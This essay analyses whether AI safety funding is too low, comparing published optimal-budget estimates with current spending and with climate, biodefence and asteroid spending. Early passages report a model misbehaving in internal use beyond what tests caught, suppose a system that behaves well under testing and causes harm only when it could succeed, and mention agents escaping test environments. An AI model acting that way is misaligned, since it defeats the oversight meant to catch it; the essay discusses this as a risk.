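If ordinary product safety also lowers catastrophic risk, the wider totals are the better measure and companies are spending far more than $1.2 billion. There is some reason to think it does. A model that reliably does what its users intend is less likely to cause a disaster by pursuing something else. Filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen protect against mass murder as well as bad publicity. Good cybersecurity makes it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a powerful model.

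Developers also discover problems through their products that they hadn't thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again.

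The same episode also gives a reason for doubt, because OpenAI's existing tests were not enough once the model could work for longer. Learning from failures works only while the failures are small enough to survive. A more capable system might behave well in every ordinary test and cause harm only when it had a real chance of succeeding, and the company would get no warning from customers' complaints.

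A panel of seven experts chosen by the Future of Life Institute graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lower on existential safety than on their handling of current harms. Anthropic got a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, OpenAI a C and a D+, and Google DeepMind a C and a D. These grades are opinions, and the institute campaigns on AI risk. But they are a reason not to assume that a company which handles current harms well has also dealt with existential risk.

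Product safety work could raise the risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI development, especially when its purpose is to make products sell. Critics also say that visible safety work helps companies recruit idealistic engineers and argue against stricter laws.

Some kinds of safety work probably reduce catastrophic risk more than others. Monitoring that can stop an agent from escaping its test environment and protecting models from theft are both directly connected to that risk, while teaching a chatbot to be polite has almost no connection to it.

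## How large the gap is under each estimate

Jones told Gilson that he couldn't name the exact amount to spend on AI safety, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Some estimates put the right amount thousands of times higher than current spending. Others, including Jones's baseline with consistent units, give no reason to spend more.

American GDP is about $33 trillion a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's latest release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The table compares each estimate with the $1.8 billion that foundations and other donors expect to give in 2026, and with the $2.5 billion that donors, governments and AI companies will probably spend together. The two totals are closer than one might expect because recipients will spend much of this year's grant money in later years.

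| Estimate | What the figure is | $ a year | Multiple of $1.8 billion | Multiple of $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline with consistent units, 1% risk | Budget | 0 | no gap | no gap |
| Shulman and Thornley, AI part of the programme | Proposal | up to $1 billion | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Donors' plans for 2026 | Spending | $1.8 billion | 1 | 0.7 |
| All safety spending in 2026 | Spending | $2.5 billion | 1.4 | 1 |
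| Corrected rule of thumb, superforecasters' risk to 2100 | Budget | $2.9 billion | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Corrected rule of thumb, AI experts' risk to 2100 | Budget | $23 billion | 13 | 9 |
| Corrected rule of thumb, 1% risk | Budget | $59 billion | 33 | 24 |
| Jones, smaller target | Proposal | $100 billion | 56 | 40 |
| Martin and Pindyck's formula, a tenth of a 0.1% annual risk removed | Ceiling | $190 billion | 106 | 76 |
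| Jones, 1% of GDP | Budget | $330 billion | 183 | 132 |
| Jones, consistent units, 3% risk | Budget | $890 billion | 495 | 356 |
| Martin and Pindyck's formula, all of that risk removed | Ceiling | $1.9 trillion | 1,060 | 760 |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, highly effective safety measures | Worldwide sacrifice | $2.5 trillion | 1,390 | 1,000 |
| Jones, average of the simulations as published | Budget | $2.7 trillion | 1,490 | 1,070 |
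| Jones, consistent units, 5% risk | Budget | $2.7 trillion | 1,520 | 1,100 |
| Jones, baseline as published | Budget | $5.2 trillion | 2,900 | 2,090 |
| *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 10% immediate risk removed | Ceiling | $16.5 trillion | 9,170 | 6,600 |

The rows marked "ceiling" give willingness to pay, so the right budget would be lower, possibly much lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure includes profits and products that people forgo because of regulation, which would not appear in any spending total.

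Including spending by companies and governments lowers every ratio by a little over a quarter. The uncertainty about how much they spend matters more, because total spending could be anywhere from $1.1 billion to $6.7 billion, which makes 1% of GDP between 50 and 290 times current spending. Estimates of the right budget vary even more. Making the units consistent takes Jones's baseline from 2,090 times current spending to no gap, and then raising the risk from 1% to 5% brings the gap back to 1,100 times.

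### American budgets and worldwide spending

Most of these budgets count only benefits to Americans, while the $2.5 billion comes from several countries. This is less of a problem than it seems for Jones's model, because Americans are equally safe whichever country pays to prevent extinction. It therefore makes sense to subtract worldwide spending from the amount Americans would want spent.

The more serious omission is what people outside the United States would pay. World consumption is between three and four times American consumption. Suppose people elsewhere value their lives at the same multiple of their consumption as Americans do, and a dollar does as much good whoever spends it. With consistent units, the first dollar in Jones's baseline then buys about $1.50 worth of safety for the world, instead of 42 cents' worth for Americans. The best worldwide budget would be roughly $1 trillion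 a year, or 400 times current spending. The baseline therefore gives a budget of zero only if the United States acts alone and ignores the benefits to other countries.

Worldwide spending has passed the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI, but their figure was for the US government, which spends far less. The main federal body for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an operating budget of $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year for the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. That minimum is less than six times the current budget, and IFP reached it by listing and costing tasks rather than by putting a value on lives.

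Other agencies fund some safety research, but their total can't be very large. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion on all non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. If it followed the proposal by Bengio and colleagues to devote a third of AI research budgets to safety and ethical use, it would spend $1.1 billion, close to what Shulman and Thornley suggested. Spending 1% of GDP on safety would take 100 times the full $3.3 billion.

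### Why a ratio can mislead

The next dollar can do more good where the gap is smaller. In Jones's baseline as published, the right budget is about 2,090 times current spending, and the first dollar buys $4.23 worth of safety. The budget is that large because the value of each further dollar falls slowly. Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI leaves no apparent gap, because worldwide spending has already passed it. But if AI work is as effective as their whole programme is on their cautious estimate, the next dollar buys $8.25 worth of safety, almost twice as much as in Jones's baseline.

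Ratios also go out of date quickly. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that spending on AI safety was about $40 million in 2019. If the optimal budget was $330 billion all along, spending was about 8,000 times too low in 2019 and is about 130 times too low now. We can infer little from this change about whether the money spent since then has made anyone safer.

### A test for additional spending

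It is more useful to ask how much a given sum would have to lower the risk to be worth spending. Suppose donors add $1.8 billion a year for ten years, roughly doubling what they plan to give in 2026. The total is $18 billion. At $10 million a life, each percentage point of extinction risk costs Americans $33 trillion. The spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by

$18 billion ÷ $33 trillion = 0.00055 percentage points

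or about 1 chance in 180,000. This counts only American lives and ignores discounting. The table repeats the calculation for larger sums and lower values of a percentage point. The $22 trillion comes from Jones's adjustments for age and discounting, and the $6.5 trillion from Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures.

| Spending over ten years | At $33 trillion per pp | At $22 trillion per pp | At $6.5 trillion per pp |
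|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | 0.00055 pp | 0.0008 pp | 0.003 pp |
| $25 billion, another $2.5 billion a year | 0.0008 pp | 0.0011 pp | 0.004 pp |
| $1 trillion, Jones's $100 billion a year | 0.03 pp | 0.045 pp | 0.15 pp |
| $3.3 trillion, 1% of GDP a year | 0.1 pp | 0.15 pp | 0.5 pp |

If the risk this decade is 1%, the $18 billion would have to remove about 1/1,800 of it to be worth spending. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk at an average of about 0.05% a decade to 2100, so the spending would have to remove about 1/90 of that risk. Both reductions seem achievable for a sum that would double donors' planned giving. A budget of 1% of GDP would have to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is a tenth of a 1% risk but twice the superforecasters' average for a decade, so their forecast cannot justify that budget, however well the money might be spent.

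The $18 billion passes a cost-benefit test even if Americans value protection from extinction at only $1.2 million a life, the figure implied by their past spending on asteroid defence. At that value, the $18 billion has to lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points, or 1 chance in 22,000, to be worth spending.

The result for a whole sum is an average, so the last few grants could still be a waste. But the same test works for a single grant: another $100 million is worth spending if it has a 1-in-33-million chance of preventing extinction, after subtracting any chance that it causes extinction. Nobody can measure a chance that small, but a reviewer can still ask what would have to happen for the grant to matter, and reject it if there is no believable answer.

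### The thousandfold claim

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, October 2025), which summarises Jones's paper, puts the gap at a factor of more than 1,000. It compares worldwide spending of "just over $100m" in 2024 with an American budget of 1–8% of GDP, and concludes that the United States alone should be spending 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

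The post converts the range into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, but the top of the range is 8% of GDP, and $1.5 trillion was only about 5%. Using 8% would have raised the highest ratio to about 23,000. The post's figure of just over $100 million for worldwide safety spending also looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million in 2024 and companies had their own safety teams.

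With current figures, 1% of GDP is about 130 times total spending, and the 8.1% average from Jones's simulations is about 1,070 times. So the claim holds only at the top of the range, and the 8.1% figure comes from the version of the model with mismatched units. With consistent units and Jones's other inputs unchanged, an American budget 1,000 times current spending requires a risk of nearly 5% over the decade. Some AI researchers would accept a figure that high, but the post is wrong to present its conclusion as following from a 1% risk.

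### The comparison with global health charities

Midtermist12, a commenter on the post, objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each. Jones uses $10 million per life, 2,000 times as much, so the same money would apparently save far more lives through those charities, and with near certainty.

Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure and count only their own citizens. A later forum post, *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* (EA stands for effective altruism), gives a better answer, which is that the two numbers "are not in the same units". The $10 million is how much people would give up to prevent a death, while the $5,000 is how much it costs to prevent one. Comparing AI safety with a health charity requires knowing how much it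 costs to save a life through AI safety.

That cost follows from the test above. If $18 billion lowers extinction risk by 0.00055 percentage points, it saves about 1,800 American lives in expectation, at $10 million each. Counting all 8 billion people in the world, it saves about 44,000 lives at roughly $410,000 each, which is still 80 times GiveWell's figure. To match the health charities' cost per life, the $18 billion would have to lower the risk by 0.045 percentage points, which works out to $400 billion per point. Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate for their whole programme is $800 billion per point, and their cautious one is $4 trillion.

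So the objection is strong for a donor who cares equally about everyone alive and has a fixed sum to give away. Such a donor should choose AI safety only if the particular grant is much better value than the average measure in that programme, or if they also care about future generations. The post on the non-EA argument agrees that highly altruistic people should fund whatever saves lives most cheaply.

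The objection is much weaker when applied to a government. The US Department of Transportation will pay $14 million for a road improvement that saves one American life, and hardly anyone thinks it should send that money abroad instead. Global health charities also couldn't absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year and still save a life for every $5,000. Midtermist12 made the same point about charities, and didn't think the objection showed that AI safety was a bad investment.

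Foreign aid can even be an argument for more safety spending. The non-EA post argues that countries which pay to save strangers abroad must care about them a little, and that preventing extinction would save all of them. It estimates how much countries care from the part of their aid budgets that saves lives, which raises the best safety budget from 1.8% of GDP to 4%, or $1.3 trillion a year. But the 1.8% comes from Jones's rule of thumb before its units are made consistent. If the amount added for altruism shrinks in the same proportion as the 1.8% when the units are corrected, the best budget is about 0.4% of GDP, or $130 billion a year.

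### How fast the field could absorb money

A budget of $330 billion would be hard to spend usefully in its first year. At about $1 million in staff costs and $1.4 million in computing per researcher, the central assumptions for AI companies, it would pay for around 140,000 researchers. Even Jones's $100 billion a year would pay for more than 40,000. By one estimate, 2,000 to 3,500 people now work full-time on AI safety.

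Spending by donors and governments has grown by about 73% a year since 2017. If total spending grew at that rate, it would reach 1% of GDP in nine or ten years, about when the period in Jones's model ends. His model assumes that society spends the full amount from the first year, and that a dollar spent then has the same effect as one spent later by a much larger and more experienced field.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how quickly the AI safety field could use new donations. In its base case, the money available each year jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation turn shares into cash. The field can use only $0.92 billion of the 2028 money effectively. About $20 billion in unused donations accumulates by 2032, and the field can't use a full year's donations until 2033. By 2035 it can use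 $14.9 billion a year, less than 0.05% of current American GDP.

PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its figures for the early years already look too low. It starts from $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, about half the central estimate of donor-funded spending that year. Donor-funded spending in 2026 is probably about $1.1 billion, more than the field could use well in 2028 under the model. The field may be able to grow faster than modeled, or it may already be wasting some of the money, but nobody has good evidence on which is true.

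The money may also come more slowly. Nan Ransohoff's forecast of about $40 billion a year from AI wealth assumes that donors give away a tenth of their $370 billion in charitable assets annually. But rich people have tended to give 1–1.5% a year, according to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, partly because advisers encourage them to put money in funds that have no deadline for giving it away. At that rate, donors would give $4–6 billion a year to all causes. If 3% of that went to AI safety, the field would get less than $170 million a year.

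Some good projects were still short of money in late 2025. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving said it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal grants of Good Ventures, its main source of money. Some were for projects that Good Ventures had chosen not to fund, such as conservative groups working on AI policy. Others were for organisations that needed a range of backers, because depending on one foundation makes them less credible with politicians. This is a funder's judgement of its own field, in an article meant to attract donors, and it predates the large increase in funding in 2026. But if the judgement is right, a new donor's money can do more good than the same amount from the largest existing donor, and a ratio of total spending to an optimal budget doesn't capture that difference.

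Computing power could absorb money faster than hiring, especially if AI systems can do much of the research, but the need for people to decide which results to trust would still be a limit. Buying chips on that scale would also leave fewer for everyone else, and one drawback would be slower AI progress. More money could also make things worse. People in the field already accuse one another of having increased the danger, and a sudden rise in funding would give grantmakers less time to tell who is right.

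These limits are a reason to increase the budget in steps, but not to keep it at its current level, because the field's capacity in 2030 depends on whom it hires and trains now.

### Spending on other risks

The US already spends heavily on climate change, a global danger that will do much of its harm in the future. Lashkari puts US spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6–1.2%, apparently of GDP. That is $200–400 billion a year, or 80 to 160 times worldwide spending on AI safety. So a budget of 1% of GDP isn't politically absurd. But much climate spending buys something people would want anyway, such as electricity from a solar farm, and most safety research has no such by-product.

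Philanthropy is a closer comparison, since climate and AI safety donors both mostly pay for research, advocacy and new organisations. Coefficient Giving put donations for climate work at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. The climate figure is 8 to 13 times the roughly $1.1 billion of donors' money that AI safety groups will spend in 2026.

The Biden administration requested nearly $18 billion a year for biodefence, a figure Shulman and Thornley used in their costing. That is seven times what the world spends on AI safety, although Ord estimated that AI was more than three times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe. If spending were proportional to his estimates, AI safety would get $59 billion a year. But the $18 billion was a request rather than actual spending, and the threat of ordinary pandemics justifies most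 of it.

Asteroid defence cost the United States less than $200 million a year in the decade to 2024, under a tenth of what the world now spends on AI safety. But the risk was also much smaller. Chevalier's figures imply that, before NASA's work, an asteroid had about a 1-in-40,000 chance per decade of wiping out the American population, which is probably too high. If the risk from AI is 1% this decade, asteroid defence got up to about 30 times as much money per unit of risk. If the AI risk is the superforecasters' 0.05%, it got less than twice as much.
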